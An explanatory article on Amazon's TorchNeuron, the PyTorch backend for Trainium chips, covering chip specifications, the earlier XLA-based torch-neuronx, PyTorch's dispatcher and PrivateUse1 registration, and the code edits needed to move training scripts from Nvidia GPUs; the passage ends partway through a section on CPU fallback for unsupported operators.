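# TorchNeuron, Amazon's open-source software for running PyTorch on Trainium chips

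## What Amazon released, and the software and chips it connects

TorchNeuron is open-source software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It lets developers write AI models in PyTorch, the toolkit most AI developers already use, and run them on Trainium, a line of chips Amazon designs. Training and using a model both consist mostly of arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers, which companies do on specialized chips called accelerators. Most PyTorch code today runs on Nvidia's accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs). Amazon wants developers to be able to run that code on Trainium by naming a different chip in it.

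AWS first showed TorchNeuron in December 2025 at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas, according to its PyTorch documentation. On 22 December, AWS (2025) announced version 2.27.0 of the Neuron SDK, its software stack for its AI chips, which included TorchNeuron as a private beta, a test version for selected customers. AWS (2026) released TorchNeuron as a public beta with Neuron 2.33.0 on 19 October 2026. The same day, Simpson (2026) wrote in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, on the PyTorch project's blog, that the source code would be published on 20 October, the opening day of the PyTorch Conference in San Jose, California.

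The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products. According to AWS's main documentation page, *What is TorchNeuron?*, it is developed openly on GitHub, and outsiders can contribute. The beta works with PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14. TorchNeuron replaces an older Amazon package that reached Trainium through the XLA compiler, and it keeps that package's name, torch-neuronx.

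The press treated the release as a move against Nvidia. Nellis (2026), in *Amazon says its AI chips will work with popular coding language*, reported for Reuters that Amazon was "seeking to erode the advantage that underpins Nvidia's dominance". Bishop (2026) covered the release for the technology site GeekWire under the headline *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool*. Accounts differed slightly on how much work it takes to switch to Trainium. Nellis wrote in one sentence that code would run "without modification" and in the next that it would run after "a single configuration change", while Cheng (2026), in *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium*, wrote of minimal code changes. Amazon's own announcement, Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, promises one configuration change and no rewrite.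 It also says that 85% of AI researchers and developers write their code in PyTorch.

PyTorch is a framework, a large collection of ready-made functions and tools that a programmer calls from the Python language after typing `import torch`. Reuters mistakenly called it "the most popular AI coding language", though the same story later correctly calls it a framework. *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* (Woollacott, 2026) also mistakenly calls it a coding language.

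TorchNeuron is feasible because a PyTorch program is an ordinary Python program, which the machine's main processor (its CPU) runs the same way whichever accelerator is attached. Amazon therefore had to supply its own version of the PyTorch functions that do the heavy arithmetic, without making its chips run Python. There are well over a thousand of these functions, so the job is large but bounded.

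### From a line of Python to a chip

Take one layer of a neural network, the unit that developers stack up to make a model. Suppose the layer receives three numbers and produces two. For each output it multiplies every input by a weight (a number that the model learned in training) and sums the results. Then it adds another learned number, the bias, and replaces anything negative with zero, a step that goes by the name ReLU. In PyTorch all of this fits on one line:

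```python
h = torch.relu(x @ W + b)
```

Suppose the inputs `x` are (1, 2, 3), the weights `W` are a grid with the rows (0.5, −1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the biases `b` are (0.5, 1). The first output is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3.5, and adding the bias gives 4. The second is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Adding the bias gives −1, which ReLU changes to 0. The layer passes (4, 0) to the next layer.

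Each of `x`, `W`, `b` and `h` is a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list is a tensor with one dimension, and a grid has two. A batch of colour photographs needs four, for the photograph, the colour channel, the row and the column. A PyTorch tensor also records what type of number it contains and, importantly for TorchNeuron, which device's memory holds it.

An operator is one basic operation on tensors. The line above contains three: a matrix multiplication (`@`), an addition and a ReLU. PyTorch's standard set of operators is called ATen, and even complex models consist of long sequences of ATen operators.

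An operator specifies only what result to compute. A kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) is the small program that computes it on a particular accelerator. A good GPU kernel for matrix multiplication divides the output into tiles and distributes them among the GPU's many processing units. A different chip has different units and memory, so it needs a different kernel for the same operator.

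One kernel can also run several operators. If three kernels handle the layer above, the first writes its result to memory, the second reads it back, adds the bias and writes the new result, and the third reads that result, applies ReLU and writes the output. A fused kernel does all three steps before writing anything, which saves two writes and two reads. On modern accelerators, these reads and writes often take longer than the arithmetic.

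TorchNeuron is a PyTorch backend, the software that runs PyTorch's operators on one kind of hardware. A backend includes the kernels, or the means of making them, and the code that manages the device's memory and queue of work. PyTorch also has backends for CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, among others. TorchNeuron's device is called `neuron`. In conference slides, AWS (2026) listed this new device alongside PyTorch's names for Nvidia's GPUs (`cuda`), Intel's (`xpu`) and Apple's (`mps`).

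The framework is what PyTorch provides around the operators to make them useful. It supplies ready-made layers, so few people write the line above by hand. It records operators as they run and can then work backwards through them to find how each weight contributed to the model's error. Training uses this information to adjust the weights. PyTorch also has tools for spreading a model across many chips and for measuring how long each part of the work takes.

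If the tensors are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, PyTorch's dispatcher checks which device holds `x` and `W` and sends the matrix multiplication to the CUDA backend. That backend normally calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix operations, which picks a kernel based on the size of the matrices, the type of number and the GPU model. For the addition and the ReLU, the backend uses simpler kernels written by PyTorch's developers. Nvidia's runtime and driver then place each kernel in the GPU's queue, and the Python program continues without waiting for the result.

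CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It consists of an extension of the C++ language, a compiler, libraries such as cuBLAS, and tools for finding errors and measuring speed. Nvidia released it in 2007, years before PyTorch existed, and supports it only on its own chips. Reuters described it more narrowly, as the tool that makes PyTorch code run well on Nvidia hardware. That description fits how most AI developers encounter CUDA, although the code and skills that developers have built up around it extend well beyond PyTorch.

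Set beside the Nvidia route, the software stack that AWS describes for Trainium looks like this:

| Layer | On an Nvidia GPU | On Trainium with TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's program | Python code that calls PyTorch | The same code, with `neuron` as the device |
| Routing of operators | PyTorch's dispatcher | PyTorch's dispatcher |
| Backend | PyTorch's CUDA backend | TorchNeuron |
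| Source of the kernels | Nvidia's libraries and PyTorch's own CUDA kernels | Mostly the Neuron Compiler, plus kernels that people write by hand |
| Loading and queueing | CUDA runtime and driver | Neuron Runtime and driver |
| Hardware | GPU | Trainium chip |

PyTorch provides the routing in both columns, and Amazon had to provide everything beneath it. The largest practical difference is easy to miss in the row on kernels. Nvidia's libraries contain kernels that engineers finished long before the developer's program started, whereas Amazon's compiler builds much of what a Trainium chip runs when the program first needs it.

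### The Trainium chips and the machines that hold them

Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, develops Trainium. Customers cannot yet buy the chips, only rent time on machines in AWS data centres, so free software for Trainium is useful only to those who pay AWS for the hardware. According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), Amazon plans direct sales from late 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has described them as a multibillion-dollar business.

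AWS also rents out Nvidia GPUs. At re:Invent in December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, said the company would deploy two million more of them over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). For many developers, moving to Trainium would therefore mean renting a different machine from the same company.

Trainium chips have compute units called NeuronCores. A Trainium3 chip has eight, and AWS lists four engines in each that run at the same time. The tensor engine does matrix multiplication, so it would compute `x @ W` in the example. The vector and scalar engines suit lighter work such as adding the bias and applying ReLU. The last engine, GPSIMD, is a more general processor for operations that don't suit the other three.

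AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* and *Trainium3 Architecture* give the speeds and memory of the three Trainium generations so far. The speeds are in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) and are theoretical peaks that real programs do not reach.

| | Trainium | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronCores per chip | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 8-bit speed (teraflops) | 191 | 1,299 | 2,517 |
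| 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 191 | 667 | 671 |
| 32-bit speed (teraflops) | 48 | 181 | 183 |
| Device memory (GiB) | 32 | 96 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Memory inside the chip's cores (MiB) | 48 | 224 | 256 |
| Link to other chips (GB per second) | 384 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

(AWS sometimes calls Trainium3 its fourth generation and sometimes its third. The higher number seems to include Inferentia, an earlier line of chips for running finished models.)

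The bit counts are the space each number takes up. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but the same circuits and memory can handle more of them in a given time. Much of today's training uses a 16-bit format, bfloat16. The 8-bit formats are harder to use without damaging the model, and one remedy is MXFP8, in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. The 2,517 teraflops that Amazon advertises for Trainium3 is for MXFP8. In 16-bit arithmetic, Trainium3 is barely faster than Trainium2, so a team that trains in bfloat16 would not see its arithmetic speed double.

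Such a team does get faster memory, which helps when the chip spends more time fetching weights than computing with them. A bigger version of the example layer, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ordinary width for a language model, has about 16.8 million weights, which take up 34 megabytes at two bytes each. To process a single input, the chip has to fetch every weight and use it for one multiplication and one addition. On Trainium3, fetching the weights from device memory takes about 7 microseconds at full bandwidth and the arithmetic takes about 0.05 microseconds at full 16-bit speed, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all of that time.

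A chatbot that writes one answer for one user, piece by piece, is in roughly this situation. Trainium2 would need nearly 12 microseconds for the same fetch, so the newer chip is about 1.7 times as fast here, even though its 16-bit arithmetic speed has hardly changed. In training, the chip handles thousands of inputs together and reuses each fetched weight thousands of times, so arithmetic speed matters far more.

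In its notes on TorchNeuron's number types, AWS names bfloat16 as the baseline for training and states that FP8 (plain 8-bit) and MXFP8 require Trainium3. Trainium2's hardware can do 1,299 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, but going by those notes, a developer using TorchNeuron's standard number types on that chip has to plan for the 16-bit figure of 667 teraflops.

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists 288 GB of memory and 8 TB per second of bandwidth for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, which came out in the same year as Trainium3. A Trainium3 chip has half the memory and about three-fifths of the bandwidth. Amazon promotes Trainium more for its cost and its use in large systems than for the performance of a single chip.

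Customers rent the chips in groups. A standard full-size Trn2 machine has 16 Trainium2 chips, and AWS links four of these machines into a 64-chip system called an UltraServer. Trn3 comes as an UltraServer in two sizes. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, one has 64 Trainium3 chips and the other has 144, and switches connect every chip to every other in both. AWS says the larger system reaches 362 petaflops (thousands of teraflops) in MXFP8 and has 20.7 TB of memory.

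Amazon advertises this 144-chip server as having up to 4.4 times the compute of a 64-chip Trn2 UltraServer. That figure is correct for 8-bit arithmetic, but about half of the increase comes from having 2.25 times as many chips, each of which is a little under twice as fast. In 16-bit arithmetic, the server has about 2.3 times the compute, and nearly all of the increase comes from the extra chips.

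On 1 December 2026 AWS presented Trainium3SR, a variant for faster inference (running finished models), according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Trainium4 should follow in the second half of 2027. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report from re:Invent, gives its current targets as ten times Trainium3's compute, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory, with up to 1,152 chips in one tightly connected system. A year earlier AWS was aiming for six times the compute and four times the bandwidth. Nobody outside Amazon can run PyTorch on Trainium4 yet.

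The TorchNeuron beta supports training and inference on Trainium2 (Trn2 machines) and Trainium3 (Trn3 machines). It does not support the first Trainium chip (Trn1) or either generation of Inferentia (Inf1 and Inf2). AWS still documents its older PyTorch packages for those chips, but PyTorch 2.9 is the last version that the XLA-based package supports. Customers with Trn1 or Inf2 machines who want a newer PyTorch from Amazon therefore have to move to newer hardware.

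## How PyTorch ran on Trainium before

Before TorchNeuron, AWS released two packages for running PyTorch on its own chips: torch-neuron in December 2019 for the first Inferentia chip, and torch-neuronx in 2022 for Inferentia2 and Trainium.

torch-neuron could only run finished models. A developer trained the model on other hardware, then called `torch.neuron.trace` with the model and an example input. The function ran the model once on that input and recorded every operator along the way. The Neuron Compiler turned the recording into a NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format) file, the kind of program that Amazon's AI chips run. The worked example from AWS was ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier. The developer could compile it on an ordinary CPU machine and then copy the result to an Inferentia machine.

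That suits a service that repeats the same calculation millions of times a day, but the recording is fixed. If the model's code contains an `if`, the recording includes only the branch that ran for the example input. Training also has to work backwards through the model and change the weights repeatedly, controlled by a Python program that its author keeps editing.

For Trainium, Amazon built torch-neuronx on PyTorch/XLA, an existing package that connects PyTorch to the XLA compiler. Google developed XLA and uses PyTorch/XLA to run PyTorch on its TPU accelerators. Amazon could connect its own compiler to PyTorch/XLA instead of writing a whole PyTorch backend. *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU*, a blog post by the developer Jifeng Wu (2026), suggests that Amazon likely also chose XLA because one Amazon compiler could then serve both PyTorch and JAX, a Google framework that also uses XLA.

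### Lazy execution

On a GPU, PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, starting each operator as soon as the Python program reaches it. PyTorch/XLA is lazy, meaning it records the operators and runs them later. It runs the example layer from earlier, `h = torch.relu(x @ W + b)`, in the following steps.

1. Python reaches `x @ W`. PyTorch/XLA records a matrix multiplication and returns a placeholder, a tensor that has a shape and a number type but no numbers yet.
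2. The addition and the ReLU add two more records, each linked to the one before. The linked records form a graph, and `h` is a placeholder too.
3. The program calls `xm.mark_step()`, the marker that ends the recording.
4. PyTorch/XLA translates the graph into XLA's format and passes it to the Neuron Compiler, which produces a NEFF.
5. The Neuron Runtime loads the NEFF onto the chip and runs it. Only now does `h` contain (4, 0).

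In training, PyTorch/XLA usually records a whole step as one graph: running the model, computing the gradients and updating the weights. It records the step again on every pass through the loop. If the new graph matches an earlier one, PyTorch/XLA reuses the compiled program.

The compiler gets many operators at once, so it can fuse them and access memory less often, but compiling takes time. In an article on training jobs, AWS said that compiling before the job starts is up to ten times as fast as compiling during it.

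Lazy execution also changed what ordinary lines of Python did. Because `print(loss)` requires an actual number, PyTorch/XLA had to stop, compile whatever the loss depended on, run it and wait for the result. `loss.item()`, the usual way to get a plain Python number out of a tensor, had the same effect. Print statements added for debugging could therefore slow training.

A debugger could trigger compilation without any print statement. The note on a change to PyTorch's code, *fixed compilations on xla tensor print*, describes a developer stepping through a single-layer function in Python's debugger. When the function ends, the debugger prints the tensor it returns. PyTorch slices a tensor to format it as text, and on an XLA device these small operations would have led to 63 compilations. The change fixed this by copying the tensor to the CPU before printing it.

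Errors were also harder to trace. If the compiler rejected an operator, the error appeared at `mark_step`, perhaps hundreds of lines after the call that caused it. Similarly, a timer around a matrix multiplication measured how long it took to record the operator. For timing the computation itself, PyTorch recommends a call that makes Python wait for the device. PyTorch's *Eager Mode + Compile API*, which introduced an experimental eager mode, lists users' confusion first among the drawbacks of the lazy design.

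Changing input shapes could cause even longer delays, because XLA compiles each graph for tensors of exact sizes. A sentence of 130 words and one of 131 need separate graphs. PyTorch's *Troubleshooting recompilations* gives the example of a loop that adds 1 to inputs of 1,000 different sizes and produces 1,000 compiled graphs.

The usual remedy is to pad inputs to a few standard lengths. If sentences run up to 512 words, padding them to 128, 256, 384 or 512 reduces the number of possible programs from 512 to four. But a 130-word sentence is then padded to 256, so almost half of the chip's work on it is processing padding.

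Padding the inputs doesn't help when the size of a tensor inside the model depends on the data. For example, `torch.nonzero` returns the positions of a tensor's nonzero entries, so its output size varies. XLA can pad some such outputs to a known maximum, but if the program needs the real size, PyTorch/XLA has to run the graph to find it. A line such as `if x[0][0] == 3:` also forces PyTorch/XLA to run the graph, and each branch then leads to a different graph. Developers could avoid this by replacing Python's `if` and `for` with special operators, but the troubleshooting page says that by then "your program is no longer very PyTorch-y".

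### What changed in a training loop

Here is a short training loop for one Nvidia GPU. The model, the data loader, the loss function and the optimizer (the object that updates the weights) already exist.

```python
device = "cuda"
model.to(device)

for data, target in loader:
    data, target = data.to(device), target.to(device)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(data), target)
    loss.backward()
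    optimizer.step()
    print(loss)
```

The version for torch-neuronx differs in four lines:

```python
import torch_xla.core.xla_model as xm       # new

device = xm.xla_device()                    # changed
model.to(device)

for data, target in loader:
    data, target = data.to(device), target.to(device)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(data), target)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
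    xm.add_step_closure(print, args=(loss,))   # changed
    xm.mark_step()                          # new
```

The import brings in the XLA functions, and `xm.xla_device()` selects a NeuronCore. `add_step_closure` delays printing until the step has run, so the printing doesn't force an extra compilation. Without `mark_step`, the recording would grow with every pass through the loop until something else forced it to run.

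Four lines are not many, and AWS's *Developer Guide for Training with PyTorch NeuronX* promises "little code change". But almost nobody rents a Trainium machine to use one core. Spreading the same loop over several cores required these further changes:

| Job | Ordinary PyTorch | torch-neuronx on XLA |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the processes | `init_process_group("nccl")` | `init_process_group("xla")`, after another import |
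| Keep the copies of the model in step | Wrap the model in `DDP` | Remove the wrapper |
| Update the weights | `optimizer.step()` | `xm.optimizer_step(optimizer)`, which also combines the cores' results |
| Feed in data | `loader` | `pl.MpDeviceLoader(loader, device)`, which also calls `mark_step` |
| Save the model | `torch.save` | `xm.save` |

The XLA functions also changed between releases. According to AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron PyTorch Framework* (2026), from PyTorch 2.8 the software warned developers to replace `mark_step` with `torch_xla.sync` and `xla_device` with `torch_xla.device`. PyTorch/XLA 2.7 had already removed `xrt_world_size` and `get_ordinal`, which a program uses to find out how many processes there are and which one it is. AWS still recommends both removed functions in its developer guide, last updated in March 2026.

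### Missing tools and developers' complaints

AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025) list the same limitations in April, May and June. torch-neuronx did not support `torch.compile`, PyTorch's function for compiling many operators together; DDP or FSDP, the standard tools for training on many chips; or GSPMD, XLA's own system for dividing a model among chips. When PyTorch 2.8 support arrived that September, AWS's *Introducing PyTorch 2.8 Support* still listed `torch.compile` and GSPMD for "a future release".

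The lack of FSDP was a serious obstacle for large models, because FSDP divides a model's weights among chips when one chip's memory can't hold them. A team that relied on it had to rewrite that part of its code, for example with Amazon's library, NeuronX Distributed. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the approach as "duct-taping Trainium to PyTorch" and said it gave people used to PyTorch on CUDA a "subpar" experience.

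AWS's 2025 notes also list bugs. Splitting a two-dimensional tensor along its second dimension could return the wrong data, and AWS pointed to an issue on PyTorch/XLA's GitHub page and suggested workarounds. Another bug could corrupt tensors during `xm.save` unless the program called `mark_step` first. PyTorch 2.6 support made training BERT, an older language model, about 10% slower. AWS suggested building a modified PyTorch/XLA from source as a workaround, and version 2.7 fixed the problem.

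Some models did not compile at all. In *Supported models*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user got an error when trying to compile a model that takes DNA sequences as input. Another user, who had hit the same error with the DNA model HyenaDNA, replied that the Neuron Compiler apparently did not yet support complex numbers. AWS has since extended the compiler's coverage of complex numbers, to 30 operations in August 2026.

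Issue 1265 on the Neuron SDK's GitHub page concerns crashes when tracing certain models, including the object detector YOLOS and the speech model wav2vec2. In its April 2026 release notes, AWS advised affected users to go back to torch-neuronx 2.8, but also announced the end of support for PyTorch 2.8.

These complaints have different causes. Recompilation comes from XLA's design and affects TPU users too, while the lack of support for complex numbers was a gap in Amazon's own compiler. Dropping XLA removes `mark_step` and the special training functions, but it doesn't by itself add support for new operations to the Neuron Compiler, which TorchNeuron still depends on.

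### The switch to TorchNeuron

On 16 December 2025, AWS (2025) announced that TorchNeuron would take over from XLA with PyTorch 2.10. The release notes that month placed the change in Neuron 2.28, the next release. It took much longer:

| Date | Neuron release | PyTorch support |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.28 | Still PyTorch 2.9 on XLA; AWS moves the switch to "a future Neuron release" |
| April 2026 | 2.29 | Still PyTorch 2.9 on XLA |
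| May 2026 | 2.30 | XLA loses support for training; AWS now expects the switch with Neuron 2.31 and PyTorch 2.12 |
| July 2026 | 2.31 | Still PyTorch 2.9; XLA inference on Trn1 and Inf2 goes into maintenance |
| October 2026 | 2.33 | TorchNeuron arrives in public beta, for PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14 |
| No date given | 2.34 | XLA loses support for inference on Trn2 and Trn3 |

TorchNeuron came five releases late, and Amazon never publicly released a package for PyTorch 2.10, 2.11 or 2.12. Amazon delayed the end of XLA training by only one release, from Neuron 2.29 to 2.30.

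AWS's *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30* (2026), dated 20 May, told customers to move to TorchNeuron and to ask their account manager for access, because it was still a private beta. For the next five months, until October, anyone without that access who wanted to train with PyTorch on Trainium had to use software that AWS no longer supported.

AWS advises inference customers on Trn2 and Trn3 to replace `trace` with `torch.compile` on TorchNeuron before Neuron 2.34, and has given them little notice. This year's releases have come six to nine weeks apart, which would put 2.34 in December 2026. If TorchNeuron is still in beta then, these customers will have to choose between beta software and an unsupported package.

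For a simple training script, moving to TorchNeuron largely means undoing the changes shown above. Developers remove the XLA imports and `mark_step`, change the device to `neuron`, and restore `DDP`, `optimizer.step()` and `torch.save`. AWS's old guide suggested a setting that switched XLA off so that the same script could also run on GPUs. Teams that followed this advice already have most of the code they need. Teams that built on NeuronX Distributed have more to rewrite. AWS is withdrawing that library too, and for inference it recommends replacing it with a plug-in for the serving program vLLM.

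Customers on older chips can't switch to TorchNeuron. For inference on Trn1 and Inf2, AWS will fix only critical bugs and security problems in the PyTorch 2.9 package, according to its *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances* (2026). The notice that ended XLA training made no exception for Trn1, so customers who still train PyTorch models there have to stay on an old Neuron release. For the first Inferentia chip, AWS has archived torch-neuron and provides security patches for only one version of the driver.

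The package name torch-neuronx now refers to both designs. A tutorial or forum answer about torch-neuronx from before October 2026 is probably about XLA, and its `mark_step` calls don't belong in a TorchNeuron program.

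## How PyTorch hands work to the chip, and what the single change is

Without XLA, a Trainium program no longer needs special calls such as `mark_step`. TorchNeuron still has to register with PyTorch both the Trainium chip and the functions that run operators on it. It does this when the program starts, through PrivateUse1, a slot that PyTorch reserves for hardware backends outside its own code.

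### Registering the chip

PyTorch's dispatcher routes operators by labels called dispatch keys. The CPU, Nvidia's GPUs and Apple's chips each have one, and every tensor carries the key of the device that holds it. PyTorch originally kept three spare keys for prototypes, according to its *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* (2023). A chipmaker could apply for a permanent key once its prototype worked.

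This became impractical as the number of chipmakers grew. Adding a key meant editing many of PyTorch's files, and the number of keys is limited because PyTorch stores a tensor's keys as bits in a 64-bit number. The project began to recommend PrivateUse1 for finished backends too, and version 2.1 made the slot much more capable.

Huawei's Ascend chips use PrivateUse1, and so does Google's new PyTorch backend for its TPUs, according to the slides *TorchTPU* (2026). A program can't use two such backends at once, but this rarely matters because few machines contain accelerators from two of these companies.

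By default, the device would have the unhelpful name `privateuse1`. A backend can change it with one call, which for Trainium would be:

```python
torch.utils.rename_privateuse1_backend("neuron")
```

After that, `neuron` works as an ordinary device name, so `torch.ones(2, device="neuron")` creates a tensor of two ones in the chip's memory. As PyTorch notes in its reference for this call, the backend must also supply the code that creates the ones. It registers such code operator by operator, in C++. Simplified, the entry for matrix multiplication would look like this:

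```cpp
TORCH_LIBRARY_IMPL(aten, PrivateUse1, m) {
  m.impl("mm", neuron_mm);
}
```

With this entry, the dispatcher calls `neuron_mm` whenever a program runs the ATen operator `mm` on tensors with the PrivateUse1 key. `mm` has other entries for CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

PyTorch loads TorchNeuron automatically when a program runs `import torch`. It finds the installed Python packages that are registered as backends and loads them, a feature called autoloading. AWS says a program needs `import torch_neuronx` only if it calls TorchNeuron's own functions, such as the one that registers a custom kernel.

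Setting the environment variable `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` to 0 turns autoloading off. A program on a Trainium machine would then have to import `torch_neuronx` before using `neuron`. A plug-in that connects vLLM to IBM's Spyre chip sets the variable to 0 because autoloading crashed its worker processes at startup.

In the beta, the standalone package supports only Ubuntu 26.04, according to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch community's forum. The `torch-neuronx` package on PyPI, the usual source of Python packages, contains only a pointer to the installation instructions, so developers have to give the installer the address of Amazon's own package repository.

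### From `model(batch)` to the chip and back

Suppose a program has moved a model containing the example layer, `h = torch.relu(x @ W + b)`, to Trainium with `model.to("neuron")`. This copied `W` and `b` into the chip's memory. The batch, which is also on the chip, contains one example, so `x` is a grid with one row, (1, 2, 3). Calling `model(batch)` runs the model's Python code on the CPU until it reaches `x @ W`.

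1. Python calls PyTorch's general operator for matrix multiplication, `matmul`. For two grids, PyTorch turns this into the simpler operator `mm`.
2. The dispatcher combines the keys of `x` and `W`. These include PrivateUse1 and a companion key, AutogradPrivateUse1, for automatic differentiation. The companion key has priority.
3. PyTorch's differentiation code records that `mm` produced this result and keeps `x` and `W` for later. It then returns `mm` to the dispatcher with the companion key switched off.
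4. The dispatcher finds the PrivateUse1 entry for `mm` and calls TorchNeuron's function.
5. TorchNeuron compiles the operator for the chip, or reuses a version it compiled earlier, and puts it in the chip's queue. Python gets back a tensor on the `neuron` device and moves on to the addition.

Only the last two steps involve Amazon's code. On an Nvidia machine, the same Python line goes through the same first three steps, with CUDA's keys in place of Trainium's.

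The record from step 3 makes training possible. Suppose a small increase in either of the layer's outputs would raise the loss (the model's error) by the same amount. The gradient of the loss with respect to `h` is then (1, 1). When the program calls `loss.backward()`, PyTorch goes through its records in reverse order, starting with the ReLU. The ReLU had replaced its second input, −1, with zero, so a small change to that input doesn't affect the loss. The gradient with respect to the ReLU's input is therefore (1, 0), and the bias has the same gradient.

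For the matrix multiplication, PyTorch has two formulas. If G is the gradient of the result, and ᵀ means swapping a grid's rows and columns, they are:

gradient of W = xᵀG  
gradient of x = GWᵀ

With G = (1, 0), the gradient of `W` has the rows (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The 2 means that raising the weight between the second input and the first output by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.2, because the second input is 2. The gradient of `x` is (0.5, 0, 1), which PyTorch computes only if an earlier layer needs it.

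Both formulas are matrix multiplications on tensors already on the chip, so the dispatcher sends them to the same TorchNeuron function as before, and Amazon didn't have to write a separate backward version. Some operators do need one. ReLU's backward step, for example, is a separate ATen operator, `threshold_backward`, which the backend has to provide. A chipmaker can also replace PyTorch's formulas by registering its own code under AutogradPrivateUse1, but this is optional.

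### The single change, tested on three programs

In its announcement, Amazon promises that PyTorch code will run on Trainium with one configuration change, but AWS says on its Neuron product page that native PyTorch code runs "unchanged." Which description is right depends mostly on how a program chooses its device.

Code that uses `torch.accelerator` needs no change. This is a set of PyTorch functions that work with whatever accelerator the machine has:

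```python
device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()
model.to(device)

for data, target in loader:
    data, target = data.to(device), target.to(device)
    # the rest of the training loop
```

`device` is `cuda` on an Nvidia machine and `neuron` on a Trn2 or Trn3 machine with TorchNeuron installed. *Introducing TorchNeuron* calls `torch.accelerator` PyTorch's recommended way to write code for any device, but a lot of existing code was written before it was available.

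Many older programs name the device once, near the top, and use that variable everywhere else. The training loop for one Nvidia GPU in the previous section is like this, and it needs one edit:

```python
device = "cuda"      # before
device = "neuron"    # after
```

Amazon's "one configuration change" refers to this case, and the claim is correct. But the sample code in *Introducing TorchNeuron* marks the line `model = MyModel().to('neuron')` as "the only change", then calls `model(batch)` without moving `batch` or `targets` to the chip. PyTorch normally stops with an error if the tensors for one operator are on different devices, so the sample works only if the data loader puts its data on the chip. AWS says in its documentation that inputs go on the `neuron` device along with the model. A script that repeats `.to("cuda")` for the model, the data and the targets needs three edits.

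Two other common features each require one more edit. A program that loads weights saved from a GPU needs to pass `map_location=device` to `torch.load`, which otherwise tries to put them back on a GPU and fails. If the program uses `torch.compile`, it has to name Neuron as the compiler backend.

Programs written only for Nvidia's chips take more work, because they tend to mention CUDA in many places:

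| Line written for Nvidia | Line for Trainium |
|---|---|
| `model.cuda()` | `model.to("neuron")` |
| `torch.autocast("cuda")` | `torch.autocast("neuron")` |
| `torch.cuda.synchronize()` | `torch.accelerator.synchronize()` |
| `torch.cuda.manual_seed_all(0)` | `torch.manual_seed(0)` |
| `from flash_attn import flash_attn_func` | No direct replacement |

The first four edits are easy, though a large project may need hundreds of them. The last line is harder to change because it uses `flash_attn`, a package of fast GPU kernels for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. Renaming the device doesn't make these kernels run on Trainium, so the developer has to switch to PyTorch's built-in attention function, or else find or write a Trainium kernel.

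Intel automates part of this work for its Gaudi accelerators. Intel's *PyTorch Support Matrix* says its GPU Migration Toolkit converts `cuda` devices to Gaudi's own device, `hpu`. AWS's overview of TorchNeuron describes no such tool. If a team has to edit all those lines anyway, it makes sense to use `torch.accelerator` where possible, so that the same code still runs on Nvidia's chips.

A short script can also depend on a library that contains CUDA code. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and maintains popular libraries for running them, had to adapt at least one of those libraries, Diffusers, which is used to generate images and video. Diffusers' *[Neuron] Add AWS Neuron (Trainium/Inferentia) as an officially supported device* records the change, which included "neuron-specific changes in the pipeline". AWS now says that Diffusers runs on TorchNeuron with no Neuron-specific path. Users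 of Diffusers may well need only one edit, partly because other people had already adapted the library.

Before renting a machine, developers can look up whether the most popular models on Hugging Face's site run unmodified on Trainium. *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?* (Corvoysier, 2026) introduced the lookup page, which also shows how many Trainium cores each model needed, how long the run took including compilation, and how much memory it used. The page provides the script, so anyone with a Trainium machine can repeat the test.

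### When an operator has no Neuron version

When a program running in eager mode uses an operator that TorchNeuron doesn't support, TorchNeuron runs that operator on the CPU and prints a warning. PyTorch provides code for this that a backend can register as the default for every operator it lacks. The code copies the inputs from the accelerator to the CPU's memory, runs PyTorch's CPU kernel and copies the result back.

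Other chipmakers do the same. Torch-Spyre's *Supported Operations* lists `argmax`, which finds the position of the largest number in a tensor, among the operators that run on the CPU instead of IBM's Spyre chip. The backend from the South Korean chipmaker Rebellions also uses the CPU, but it hides the messages by default, according to its RBLN documentation. Amazon's choice to show a warning is better, because otherwise the only symptom would be a slow program.

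It can be very slow, especially if the operator is inside a loop. Most large models contain one, since their code runs a series of similar layers in turn:

```python
for layer in self.layers:
    x = layer(x)
```

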